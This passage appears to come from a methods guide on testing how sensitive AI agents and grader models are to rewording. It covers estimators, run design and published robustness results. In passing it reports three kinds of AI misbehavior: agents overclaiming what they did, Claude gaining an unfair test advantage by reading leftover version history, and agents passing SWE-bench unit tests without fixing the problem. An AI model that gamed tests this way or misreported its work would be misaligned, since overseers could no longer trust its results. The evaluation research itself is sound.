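Romanou and colleagues count a change as preserving meaning if the correct answer stays the same and the question keeps all the information needed to reach it. They applied this standard to the four changes most likely to do damage: typos, deleted function words, merged words and split words. GPT-5 judged 100 examples of each change on each of six benchmarks, 2,400 in all, and found that 99.8 percent kept the crucial information. The five exceptions involved words or symbols that the logic depended on. For instance, splitting "greater than" can change a comparison, and deleting "of" or "to" can make the relation between two quantities ambiguous.

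Three expert annotators labelled a smaller sample of the same changes, 35 for each combination. Their labels differed from the model's in 6 percent of cases, so the true share of damaged questions could be well above 0.2 percent. The 99.8 percent figure also excludes paraphrases, whose quality the annotators rated on a five-point scale instead. About 98 percent of those ratings were 4 or 5, but a high quality rating doesn't establish that the answer stayed the same.

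A similar check on instructions for agents shows that the result depends on how votes are combined. For *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026), three researchers compared 328 reworded instructions with the originals before any agent had run. By majority vote, 98.8 percent asked for the same task. All three judged the task to be the same in only 88.1 percent, so at least one of them saw a different task in the other 39 pairs. An agent might too, so those pairs deserve repair or removal even where the majority approved them.

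*AgentRobustBench* (2026) uses a finer scale for agents that call tools. A pair of texts scores 5 if the intent and information are identical, and 3 if the intent is the same but a parameter or constraint has become ambiguous. GPT-5.4 gave all 50 sampled rewordings of user queries a 5. The paper's main figure for each type of change is the share of pairs that scored 1 or 2, which was zero in every case. That threshold is too lenient for a crossed test, because one ambiguous parameter can make an agent change the wrong record.

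### Requests with more than one reasonable reading

Sometimes the original request is ambiguous. Suppose a customer with an order on the way writes "Change my delivery address to 12 Oak Street". This could mean the address for that order or the address saved in the account for future orders. The tester means the order's address and counts a run as a success only if that address changes.

A paraphrasing model then produces "Please deliver to 12 Oak Street" and "Update my delivery address to 12 Oak Street". Both are fair paraphrases, but the first suggests changing the order and the second suggests changing the address saved in the account, and a sensible agent will follow those suggestions every time. If half of the wordings suggest each change, the task has a failure rate of 0.5 and a variance between wordings of 0.25, the largest possible. The agent then appears extremely sensitive to wording,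 even though it followed each text reasonably.

Repeated runs may not reveal the ambiguity. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) examines programming problems with missing details and finds that models often settle on one interpretation, so their answers agree. If the agent in this example always changed the saved address, the failure would recur under every wording and seem to come from the task.

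Such gaps are common. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) cites an earlier finding that about 44 percent of the problem descriptions in code benchmarks contain ambiguity that needs repair. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that models still met 41.1 percent of the requirements that the prompt left out, but incomplete prompts were twice as likely to give worse results when the model or prompt changed. In text classification, *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) attributes a significant part of measured sensitivity to prompts that don't fully specify the task.

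The tester can add the missing detail to every wording ("for the order I placed on Monday") or accept either end state. But real customers leave details out, so a test with no ambiguous requests would overestimate the agent's performance. It is better to keep ambiguous requests in a separate set, where a reasonable interpretation or a clarifying question counts as success.

### When the grader causes the difference

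Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the prompt sensitivity in published studies comes from how researchers score answers. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, which varied the instructions, the request for an answer and the option labels but left the questions unchanged.

They object to two common scoring methods. In likelihood scoring, the software compares the probabilities that a model assigns to the listed options and picks the most probable one, so the model never writes an answer. In rigid matching, a program looks for an answer in a fixed format or counts the words that the model's answer shares with a reference answer. Either method can mark a model wrong when it would have given the correct answer in a different form, and a new template often changes the form of a model's answers.

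Hua and colleagues compared these methods with a grader model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was given the question, the correct answer and the response. The largest change was for Gemma 2, a small open model, on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Under likelihood scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 percent depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the grader model, the standard deviation was half a point. The rankings of four open models also became more consistent across templates. The average correlation between rankings rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge, but only from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

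On a mathematics benchmark, a program that checked whether two expressions were mathematically equal gave results about as stable as the grader model's. People also marked 600 answers from each benchmark, and their verdicts closely matched the grader's.

The objection is convincing for average scores, but an average can stay steady while results on individual questions change, as happened with agent B. There are signs of this in the human marks. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2's average barely moved across the 12 templates, yet it answered 14 percent of the sampled questions correctly with some templates and incorrectly with others. Across all six benchmarks, the share of questions with such mixed results was 27 percent. Each template had only one run per question, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

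Bellibatlu and colleagues reply that a grader model is itself sensitive to wording. They found that rewording a grader's instructions reduced its agreement with itself more than repeating the same instructions did. A differently worded grading prompt might therefore have given Hua and colleagues a different failure rate. This doesn't overturn their result, because they kept the grader's instructions fixed for each benchmark and got similar results on ARC-Challenge with a second grader. The style of the answers also varies from one template to the next, and the grader may not treat all styles alike.

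For agents, the objection is much weaker when the tester grades the final state of a database or file system. The renewal setting is either on or off, however the agent words its closing message. The objection applies again if success also depends on what the agent tells the customer, or if a program has to extract an answer from the agent's text.

Checks on the end state can still be too rigid. Zhou and colleagues note that requiring an exact match with one expected database can reject other valid ways to resolve a request. For example, a customer might accept either store credit or a card refund. If one wording leads the agent to issue the credit and another leads it to refund the card, a check for the card refund will record a failure that depends on wording. Unit tests, the small programs that check code, can have the same fault. A test that calls a function by name can reject a working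 solution if the rewording left out that name.

Other checks are too lenient. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) cites evidence that for 5.3 percent of tasks in one version of SWE-bench, agents could pass the unit tests without fixing the reported problem. If a faulty solution passes under every wording, the test misses a failure that many users would encounter.

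If a tester needs a grader model, the grader should not see the customer's wording, so that the wording can affect the score only through what the agent did. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) replays recorded sessions between developers and coding agents. Its grader reads the goals, the agent's messages and actions, and the changes to the code, but none of the user's messages.

### Checklist for a set of wordings

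- Write down the required end state, and what must stay unchanged, before collecting any wordings.
- Take wordings from logs or from several people where possible, and use model paraphrases to extend the set.
- Give every wording of a task the same facts, limits, answer format and polarity.
- Have at least two people compare each wording with the written end state before any agent runs, and repair or remove those on which they disagree.
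- Look for a second reasonable reading. Add the missing detail, accept both outcomes or move the request to a separate set.
- Keep the wording hidden from any grader model.
- If one wording fails on every run, read the transcripts before blaming the agent.

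## Running the test and reading the result

Once the wordings are ready, the tester has to choose tasks, run the agent under realistic conditions and count the right things. Mistakes at this stage can make runs fail together more or less often than they would for customers.

### Choosing tasks and setting up the runs

The tasks should be a random sample of what customers ask for, because $m$, $J_{same}$ and $J_{para}$ are averages over tasks. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. That suits a team trying to improve an agent, but a set chosen this way overstates how often the agent fails for customers.

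Each task needs at least two wordings, with at least two runs of each. If the tester shuffles all the runs, a temporary fault is unlikely to affect every run of one task or wording. Spreading the runs over several days also helps. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* mentions that success rates seem to vary with the time of day, probably because the service slows down when it is busy, though the company hasn't measured this formally.

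Every run has to start from a clean copy of the environment. Leftover files or exhausted memory can make several runs fail for the same reason, which inflates both joint failure rates. Leftovers can also help the agent. In some internal tests, Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history from earlier runs. Microsoft (2026) warns that user names, workspace paths and directory names can influence an agent too, so a customer record named "deletion_test" might influence the support agent.

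The test should use the same settings as deployment, including the model version, the operator's instructions, the tools, the temperature and the limits on time and memory. Anthropic ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six resource limits. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones. Removing the limits cut infrastructure errors from 5.8 to 0.5 percent and also let the agent finish approaches that needed a lot of memory.

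Changing a setting partway through a test makes the results hard to interpret, because a few runs rarely show whether the change mattered. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) varied a coding agent's information, reasoning, instructions to check its work, time limit and model on four scientific tasks. About 54 percent of the variance in scores was between repeated runs of the same configuration.

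### Recording the failure that matters

Suppose the support agent fails on 10 percent of its runs, usually by asking a needless question, and deletes the account on 1 percent. A needless question wastes a minute of the customer's time, while a deletion may lose all their files. The tester should therefore record deletion as a separate outcome, scored 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, and calculate $m$, $J_{same}$ and $J_{para}$ for it as well as for task success.

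Refusals, unreadable answers and crashes each need their own label. In the JudgeSense study of grader models, Bellibatlu and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 24.7 percent of its calls about medical passages. Counting those refusals as unreadable answers would have raised the reported format error rate from 22.4 to 41.7 percent. A run should be repeated if it crashed for a reason that only the test equipment could cause, but a crash that customers would also experience is a real failure.

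A grader model adds its own noise, which shows up as chance failures. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tests whether agents claim to have done more than they did. To check its grader, it had the same model grade each of 774 agent runs eight times. All eight verdicts agreed for 91.1 percent of the runs, and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7 percent of the time. An error rate of 2 percent matters little for a common failure, but if a failure occurs on only 1 percent of runs, false alarms could outnumber real cases, so a person should confirm the failures the grader flags. *TenetBench* (2026) hides the grader's verdict from the people who check it, because annotators who see a verdict tend to approve it.

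### Estimating the rates from pairs of runs

Suppose task $t$ has $W$ wordings with $R$ runs of each, and $k_w$ runs fail under wording $w$. The estimates for that task are

$$\hat{J}_{same}(t) = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{w}\frac{k_w(k_w-1)}{R(R-1)} \qquad\qquad \hat{J}_{para}(t) = \frac{1}{W(W-1)}\sum_{w \neq w'}\frac{k_w k_{w'}}{R^2}$$

The left-hand formula gives the share of same-wording pairs in which both runs fail, and the right-hand formula gives this share for cross-wording pairs. $J_{same}$ and $J_{para}$ are the averages of these shares over tasks, with each task weighted equally. $m$ is the average share of failed runs.

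Suppose the cancellation task has three wordings with four runs each, and the agent fails four runs under the first wording, one under the second and none under the third. Each wording has six pairs of runs, making 18 same-wording pairs. Both runs fail in six of these, all under the first wording, so the task contributes 6/18, or 0.33, to $J_{same}$. There are 48 cross-wording pairs. Both runs fail in the four that pair a failure under the first wording with the single failure under the second, so the task contributes 4/48, or 0.08, to $J_{para}$.

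Each pair must consist of two different runs. A common shortcut squares the observed failure rate for each wording, but this also pairs every run with itself, so each failed run is counted as a pair of failures. For agent C, the purely random agent with a 10 percent failure rate, the shortcut with two runs per wording would give a $J_{same}$ of 0.055 on average instead of the true 0.01.

### Resampling whole tasks

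The uncertainty has to be estimated from the variation between tasks, because the runs of one task are not independent evidence about other tasks. A bootstrap does this by randomly drawing as many tasks as the original set contains, with replacement, so some tasks appear more than once and others not at all. The tester keeps all the runs of each drawn task, recalculates the rates and repeats the process a few thousand times. The middle 95 percent of the results forms the confidence interval. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) uses 5,000 such resamples in a study of coding agents. The study's main experiment has 136 tasks, each run four times in every condition.

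If several tasks come from one source, such as variations on a single customer's case, the tester should resample sources rather than tasks. The 250 items in one part of JudgeSense come from only 50 medical topics. Bellibatlu and colleagues repeated their analysis by topic, and their conclusions held.

Intervals that reflect only repeated runs are too narrow for claims about new tasks. Messing reanalysed the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard, whose published intervals cover reruns of the same 89 tasks. Of the 16 pairs of models next to each other on the leaderboard, four had intervals that didn't overlap. After Messing included the variation between tasks and between the programs that run the agents, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

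### JudgeSense as a model design

JudgeSense is a good model for a crossed test, although it tests graders instead of agents. Each item goes to a grader four times, twice under wording A and twice under wording B. For example, one wording for a factual item is "Is this statement factually correct?" and the other is "Is the following statement accurate?", while the statement stays the same.

Bellibatlu and colleagues calculate how often the verdict is the same across the two wordings and subtract how often it is the same when a wording is repeated. A negative result means that rewording changes verdicts more often than repetition does.

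They applied this to 880 human-labeled items and 25 graders from eight developers, none of them OpenAI. The graders judged whether a statement was true (250 items), how coherent a summary was on a scale of 1 to 5 (250), which of two passages was more relevant to a query (250) and which of two responses was better (130). For the two comparisons, each grader saw both orders, so always answering "A" gave no advantage. All but one grader ran at temperature zero.

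| Judgement | Graders included | Average change in agreement | Larger than 0.02? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence, 1 to 5 | 19 | −0.181 | Yes |
| Factual accuracy | 24 | −0.057 | Yes |
| Better response | 20 | −0.045 | Not established |
| More relevant passage | 24 | −0.034 | Not established |

Rewording reduced agreement for all four judgements. The last column shows whether the loss was clearly larger than 0.02, the smallest effect the researchers considered meaningful. They chose that threshold after seeing the first grader's results. All four losses would have passed this test if every grader counted as independent evidence, but seven of the 25 graders came from one developer and may share weaknesses. With the graders grouped by developer, only the losses for coherence and factual accuracy were clearly larger than 0.02.

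The effect for coherence is large partly because graders chose from five options, so a rating could easily shift by one point. When the researchers merged the ratings into high and low, the loss shrank from 0.181 to 0.074. The same problem would arise when comparing an agent test that uses partial scores with a pass-or-fail test.

For results with only two values, agreement converts directly into the joint failure rates. Two runs disagree if exactly one of them fails, which happens with probability $2(m - J)$, where $J$ is the joint failure rate for that kind of pair. The change in agreement is therefore

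$$\left[1 - 2(m - J_{para})\right] - \left[1 - 2(m - J_{same})\right] = -2\left(J_{same} - J_{para}\right)$$

This is minus twice the part of the variance due to wording. The loss of 0.057 for factual accuracy corresponds to a wording part of about 0.03.

### How noise can pass for robustness

One version of DeepSeek V4 Flash, used as a grader, gave the same coherence rating across wordings for 62.8 percent of items and across exact repeats for 63.0 percent. The gap of 0.2 percentage points is weak evidence that the grader is robust to rewording, because its ratings already vary so much on exact repeats that rewording has little agreement left to reduce.

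Suppose a support agent always fails under one wording of a task and never under another. Repeated runs of the same wording always agree and runs of different wordings never do, so rewording lowers agreement by 100 percentage points. Suppose instead that the agent is noisier, failing on 70 percent of runs under one wording and 30 percent under the other. Repeated runs then agree 58 percent of the time and runs of different wordings 42 percent, a drop of only 16 points, even though the choice of wording still more than doubles the chance of failure.

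Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret a result if agreement on repeats is below 0.90. They set this floor after a misconfigured pilot, in which agreement on repeats was only 0.864 and the effect of wording disappeared. The floor removed 11 of the 98 combinations of grader and judgement. It also raised the headline result, the average loss for coherence, from 0.158 to 0.181. A result above the floor can still be uninformative. In 36 of the remaining 87 combinations, the test was too small to reliably detect an effect of the size it measured.

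For pass-or-fail results, a floor of 0.90 means the chance part of the variance, $m - J_{same}$, can't exceed 0.05. The rule gives no protection when failures are rare. An agent that deletes accounts at random on 1 percent of its runs still passes, because most runs contain no deletion and two runs therefore agree 98 percent of the time.

Noise also changes with the software around the model. The researchers retested Claude Haiku 4.5 as a grader inside an agent harness, the program that runs a model as an agent. When it judged coherence, its agreement on repeats fell from 0.998 to 0.684 and its agreement across wordings fell from 0.792 to 0.560. The measured loss from rewording, which is the difference between the two, therefore shrank from 0.206 to 0.124 even though the grader had become less reliable. Across the four judgements, the loss shrank by 40 to 86 percent. The harness sent items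 in batches of fifty and the researchers couldn't set the temperature, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. The change is still a reason to test an agent in the software that customers will use.

This problem affects conclusions about whether wording matters, but it doesn't make $J_{para}$ wrong. If the tester wants to know how often two customers will both see a failure, the measure should include random variation.

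### Comparing majorities over many repeats

Another approach is to run each wording many times and compare the most common results. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models to choose the better of two responses to 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, 13.6 percent of a model's verdicts differed from its majority verdict on the same question.

The test of wording was smaller, with ten questions, two wordings and 20 runs of each. Rewording changed the majority verdict in five of the 20 combinations of grader and question. Taking a majority removes much of the noise, but not all. If a grader prefers one response 55 percent of the time, two sets of 20 runs under the same wording will produce opposite majorities about 29 percent of the time. Some of the five changes may therefore be due to chance. A tester can check for this by splitting the repeats of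 each wording in half and counting how often the two halves disagree.

The majority outcome across runs is a poor measure of rare failures. If a rewording raised the rate of account deletion from 1 to 40 percent, most runs would still leave the account intact. Comparing the failure rates would reveal the change.

### Dividing a budget

With a fixed number of runs, adding tasks usually gives more information than repeating the same ones. Mustahsan and colleagues show this for the average success rate. If the variance between tasks is five times the variance between runs, 400 runs spread over 100 tasks give a standard error 68 percent lower than 400 runs over ten.

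One run per task would be best for that purpose, but *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that it can't show whether further runs would agree. The smallest crossed test, with two wordings and two runs of each, is a good compromise. In the first worked case above, where $J_{same}$ is 0.07 and $J_{para}$ is 0.04, running this test on 400 tasks would estimate each rate to within about 2 percentage points. Spending the same 1,600 runs on 100 tasks, with four wordings and four runs of each, would estimate them to within 3 to 4 points.

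Messing's framework, *total evaluation error*, extends this calculation to wordings. Leaving out the terms for temperature and choice of model, the variance of an average score from $N$ tasks, $V$ wordings and $R$ runs of each is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{task}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{wording}}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_{task \times wording}}{NV} + \frac{\sigma^2_{run}}{NVR}$$

Adding tasks doesn't reduce the second term, which applies to text that the operator sends with every request. The third term includes the effect of customers' own wordings.

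Messing estimated these terms for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Differences between questions accounted for about 80 percent of the variance and prompt terms for 2.7 percent. In simulations with 200 questions, the best plan was to use every question before adding wordings. At the larger budgets, this plan had about half the error of one that used a single wording. Asking each question three times in the same words gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of the best plan.

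The 2.7 percent is wording's share of the variance of a benchmark average, not of single outcomes. Averaging shrinks the effects of wording and chance much more than the effect of the task. In the worked example, the task, the wording and chance each account for a third of the variance of a single run. For an average over 200 tasks, with four wordings of each task and eight runs of each wording, the shares are 78, 20 and 2 percent. An operator who saw only the shares for the average might dismiss chance failures, even though averaging does not make them less likely for an individual customer.

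A faulty wording can also dominate the result. Messing excluded a fifth prompt because it did not tell the model to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off. Including it and scoring the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised the prompt share from 2.7 to 70 percent.

Messing recommends a small pilot to find where the variance lies. The pilot can also show which tasks need more repeats. In *ContractBench* (2026), which tests agents that face time limits and expiring data, eight of 33 tasks produced most of the variation between runs. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) describes a method that uses a pilot to estimate how noisy each task is, then gives the noisier tasks more of the remaining runs. Each task should still have equal weight in the final averages, or the noisier ones will count too much.

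### How many runs are enough

Microsoft advises developers to run each scenario at least five times. Mustahsan and colleagues suggest more runs, enough for the intraclass correlation to stop changing. In their tests, that took 8 to 16 runs per question for structured tasks and 32 or more for complex reasoning.

Their formula causes part of that slow settling. It measures the variance between the average scores of different questions, and with few runs those averages contain random variation. The formula treats this variation as a difference in difficulty, which inflates the correlation, much as squaring a failure rate inflates the estimate by pairing each run with itself. For GPT-4o on the hardest questions, the reported correlation fell from 0.43 with two runs to 0.34 with eight and 0.30 with 64. If the true value were 0.30 throughout, the formula would give about 0.48, 0.36 and 0.31. Using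 only pairs of different runs avoids this bias, so two runs per wording are enough to estimate $J_{same}$ if there are many tasks.

Judging a single task or wording takes more runs. In Yagubyan's tests, the majority result of 11 runs matched that of 50 runs about 95 percent of the time on average. For the less stable questions, even the majority result of 15 runs matched only 90 percent of the time. Ruling out a failure is even harder. If an agent succeeds on all ten runs of one wording, its true failure rate on that wording could still be as high as 26 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

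### Replaying rare failures

If an agent deletes an account on one run in 1,000, a crossed test would need about 50,000 runs to collect 50 deletions. An operator's logs may already contain that many deletions. The tester can take a random sample of logged failures, restore each starting state in a safe copy of the environment, and rerun the task with the original wording and with new wordings.

The share of same-wording replays that fail estimates $J_{same}/m$, and the share of new-wording replays that fail estimates $J_{para}/m$. This works because wordings appear among the failures in proportion to how often they fail. A wording that always fails contributes ten times as many failures as an equally common one that fails on a tenth of its runs. The average failure rate of the wordings in the sample is therefore

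$$\frac{\mathrm{E}\left[p(t,w) \times p(t,w)\right]}{\mathrm{E}\left[p(t,w)\right]} = \frac{J_{same}}{m}$$

With a new wording, $q(t)$ replaces the second $p(t,w)$, and the result is $J_{para}/m$.

The tester must leave the original run out of the recurrence rate, because it failed by definition. With ten replays, including it would make the apparent rate at least 1 in 11, or 9 percent, even for a chance failure with a true rate of 0.1 percent.

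Suppose the tester samples 50 failures and replays each one ten times in the same words and once under each of ten new wordings, 1,000 runs in all. If the failures come from the same mixture as in the first worked case, the expected results are:

| Source of the failure | Failures in the sample | Same-wording replays that fail | New-wording replays that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task always fails | 10 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
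| A quarter of the task's wordings always fail | 20 | 200 of 200 | 50 of 200 |
| The task fails on a quarter of runs | 20 | 50 of 200 | 50 of 200 |
| All | 50 | 350 of 500 (70%) | 200 of 500 (40%) |

With $m$ at 0.001, these shares give a $J_{same}$ of 0.0007 and a $J_{para}$ of 0.0004.

The margins of error are about 10 points for the 70 percent and 9 for the 40 percent. They would be about 4 points if the 500 replays of each type were independent, but the ten replays of one failure mostly give the same result. The bootstrap should therefore resample the original failures, or their tasks if some tasks appear more than once. If the sample happened to include 14 tasks that always fail instead of 10, replaying the same failures more often would not correct the error. Raising the number of replays per failure from ten to 100 of each type would barely change the margins. Spreading the original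 1,000 replays over 250 failures, with two of each type per failure, would reduce both margins to about 5 points.

The sample of failures has to be random. Bug reports don't provide one because, as Anthropic notes, user feedback is self-selected and skews towards severe problems. Engineers often remember the failures that several customers reported, and those are more likely to recur. Even a sensible filing rule can distort the result. If a team logs only the failures that an engineer has reproduced once, it leaves out an average of 15 of the 20 erratic failures in the example, and the same-wording share rises from 70 to 89 percent.

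Some logged failures come from a false alarm by the grader or an outage at the billing service, not from the agent. They won't recur on replay, so they look like chance failures. The tester should read the original transcripts and label these cases separately.

### From results to a diagnosis

Testing only at temperature zero can give the wrong diagnosis. Suppose an agent at its normal temperature fails on a quarter of its runs, whatever the wording. At temperature zero, each wording leads to nearly the same response every time, so the agent might always fail under a quarter of the wordings and never under the others. The failure would then seem to depend on wording, even though it happens by chance in deployment. If the most likely response is correct under every wording, the test would miss a failure that still occurs in deployment.

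The setting also leaves some random variation. In Yagubyan's tests, it reduced the share of verdicts that went against the majority from 13.3 to 2.8 percent for one grader, but only from 13.9 to 7.9 percent for the other.

A task that fails on every run also needs checking. According to Anthropic, when the strongest current models have a success rate of zero over many runs, the task is most often broken. A working reference solution shows that the task can be solved and that the grader accepts a correct result.

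The table below applies to average rates. For replays, "close to $m$" means that nearly 100 percent fail, and "close to $m^2$" means that they fail at about the agent's usual rate.

| Pattern | Likely diagnosis | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| $J_{same}$ and $J_{para}$ are both close to $m$ | Failures keyed to meaning | Does a reference solution pass? Are the wordings varied enough? |
| $J_{same}$ is close to $m$ and $J_{para}$ is close to $m^2$ | Failures keyed to wording | Do the failing wordings ask for the same task? |
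| Both are close to $m^2$ | Chance failures at a similar rate on all tasks | Did outages or grader errors cause them? |
| Both are about equal, well above $m^2$ and well below $m$ | Some tasks fail erratically under any wording | Do more repeats reveal differences between wordings that noise was hiding? |
| $J_{para}$ is clearly between $m^2$ and $J_{same}$, and $J_{same}$ is clearly below $m$ | A mixture | How large are the three parts of the variance, and what is each task's own failure rate? |
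| $J_{para}$ is higher than $J_{same}$ by more than sampling error | A fault in the test | Did the tester repeat only the original wordings, or run different wordings during the same outage? |
| At temperature zero only, $J_{same}$ is close to $m$ and $J_{para}$ is much lower | Failures keyed to wording, or chance failures that the setting has frozen | Do the same wordings keep failing at the deployment temperature? |
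| At temperature zero only, no run fails | Chance failures may still occur in deployment | Do failures appear at the deployment temperature? |

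## What has been measured in models and agents

Most published tests either repeat each task, which isolates the part of the variance due to chance, or reword it, which isolates the part due to meaning. Few do both, so few can isolate the part due to wording. Many studies report only how much average accuracy changes after rewording, which doesn't measure any of the three parts.

### Typos, padding and paraphrases

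Romanou and colleagues ran Brittlebench on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families. The models answered questions rather than acting as agents. For the main results, the researchers used six multiple-choice benchmarks, changed each question in 15 ways and ran each version once. Six of the changes damage words or spacing, for example with typos. Three pad the question with five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end, and three add material such as a persona or an emotional appeal. The other three are paraphrases written by GPT-4o.

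The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy some of the models lost, averaged over the six benchmarks.

| Model | Accuracy on original questions | Loss from typos | Loss from quotation marks | Loss from the worst paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 4.3 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 4.6 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 0.6 |
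| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.3 | 21.6 | None (accuracy rose) |

Typos cost every model several points, but they were much denser than in ordinary messages. Paraphrases cost most models less than a point.

GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning, is the exception. It lost about 5 points on each kind of paraphrase, but it also lost 3.7 points when the only change was extra space around punctuation. Ten of the 15 changes lowered its score by 3.5 to 5.7 points, although they have little in common. Such similar losses may come from something other than wording, perhaps an unusually good run on the original questions. Each version had only one run, so there is no way to check this.

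The effect of a change also depends on the task. Damage to words and spacing reduced Llama 3.3 70B's success on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from 47.6 to 1.8 percent, because the damage ended up in the code. On school mathematics problems, the model's success fell only from 53.8 to 50.5 percent.

Step-by-step reasoning helped only a little. With it, Claude Opus 4.5 lost an average of 2.4 points to typos, deleted function words and extra spaces, compared with 2.8 points without it.

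### From a brittleness score to a correlation between users

Romanou and colleagues also calculate a *brittleness score*, the share of the variance in results that lies between versions of the same question. With one run per version, this share contains both the wording part and the chance part:

$$\Pi = \frac{(J_{same} - J_{para}) + (m - J_{same})}{m(1-m)} = \frac{m - J_{para}}{m(1-m)}$$

Subtracting the score from one leaves the meaning part as a share of the total, which is the correlation between two users who phrase the same task differently:

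$$1 - \Pi = \frac{J_{para} - m^2}{m(1-m)} = \rho_{para}$$

For most of the open-weight models, the score was about 0.5, so the correlation is also about 0.5. For the two commercial models, the score was above 0.25, so the correlation is somewhat below 0.75. Suppose a model fails on 22 percent of questions. When it fails on one user's question, it also fails on the same question in another form about 61 percent of the time if the correlation is 0.5, and about 80 percent of the time if it is 0.75.

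Running each version only once does not distort this estimate, because two users can also get different results by chance. It misleads only readers who attribute the whole score to wording.

There are other reasons to treat the correlation as approximate:

- Nine of the 15 changes are damaged words, odd spacing or padding. Customers rarely put five quotation marks around a request, so realistic wordings might give a higher correlation.
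- All versions of a question come from one original text. Two customers who start from their own situations may write requests that differ more, which would lower the correlation.
- Claude Opus 4.5 ran at temperature zero. More randomness in deployment would also lower the correlation.
- The score compares questions only with others from the same benchmark. Suppose a model fails on 5 percent of one benchmark and 35 percent of another, with a correlation of 0.5 within each. For users who bring questions from both in equal numbers, the correlation is 0.57.
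- The average result for a question over about 15 versions still contains some noise, which the method counts as difficulty. A true correlation of 0.50 would appear as about 0.53.

On multiple-choice questions, a model that doesn't know the answer may also guess differently from version to version. Differences between versions of a question accounted for more than half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA, while differences between questions accounted for most of it on the other four benchmarks. Romanou and colleagues suggest that many models are now about equally good at MMLU and GPQA, so the models differ mainly in their sensitivity to a question's form. Guessing could be part of the explanation for GPQA, which is much harder for the smaller models.

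Paraphrases lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by at most 0.4 points, yet more than a quarter of the model's variance lies between versions of a question. The damaged versions account for some of this, but paraphrases can contribute too, because gains and losses on individual questions may cancel out in the average, as they did for agent B. Gains and losses also partly cancelled out when the same model was compared with and without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy by 2.3 points over 83,870 questions, but the result changed on 5.8 percent of them: 4.1 percent were right only with reasoning and 1.7 percent only without it.

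### Repeated runs of agents

The best current figures for agents come from Rabanser and colleagues, who tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The newest, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, came out in April and May 2026. The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve web searches, files and several steps of reasoning, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The researchers ran each original instruction five times.

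Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's online dashboard, lists the corrected scores. Outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87, averaged over the two benchmarks. A reader can convert these scores into the chance part of the variance:

$$m - J_{same} \approx \frac{1 - C_{out}}{4 \times 0.8}$$

The 4 comes from the definition of the score. The 0.8 corrects for the tendency of five runs to agree by luck.

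GPT-5.5, for example, has an outcome consistency of 0.71, which gives a chance part of about 0.09. Princeton's *Agent* page for the model lists its accuracy as 62.8 percent on one benchmark and 79.5 percent on the other, which gives an average total variance of about 0.20. Chance therefore accounts for about 46 percent of the variance, and the correlation between two runs of the same wording is about 0.54. The purely random agent C has the same consistency score with five runs, but GPT-5.5 fails more often, so its total variance is higher.

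The same calculation for all 15 agents gives only a minimum for the share due to chance, because the dashboard's main table averages accuracy over the two benchmarks. The minimum ranges from about 25 to 56 percent, with a median of 41 percent. The correlation between runs of the same wording is therefore at most 0.44 to 0.75, depending on the agent. The correlation between runs by users who phrase the task differently should be no higher, if the benchmark's wordings are typical.

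An agent can do better than these averages on a single benchmark. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA lists the top-ranked agent with an accuracy of 68.5 percent and an outcome consistency of 0.84. From these figures, chance makes up about 23 percent of the variance, which implies a correlation of 0.77.

Mustahsan and colleagues found similar values with older models and different agent software. Their intraclass correlations ranged from about 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. They used one wording per question, so these are also correlations between runs of the same wording. In both studies, chance caused a substantial part of the variation in agents' results, but neither set of figures shows how much of the rest comes from wording.

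The least accurate agent on the dashboard succeeds on 16.7 percent of its runs, but its outcome consistency is 0.80, higher than that of many agents that succeed far more often. Rabanser and colleagues also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task, which makes their runs vary more.

### What the corrected version changed

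*New Paper*, a post that announced the preprint, reported outcome consistency of 30 to 75 percent, using an earlier formula. That formula gave no credit for partial agreement, so the scores were the share of tasks on which every run had the same result. On the other 25 to 70 percent, at least one run differed. These scores are useful for understanding those models, but they aren't comparable with the new ones.

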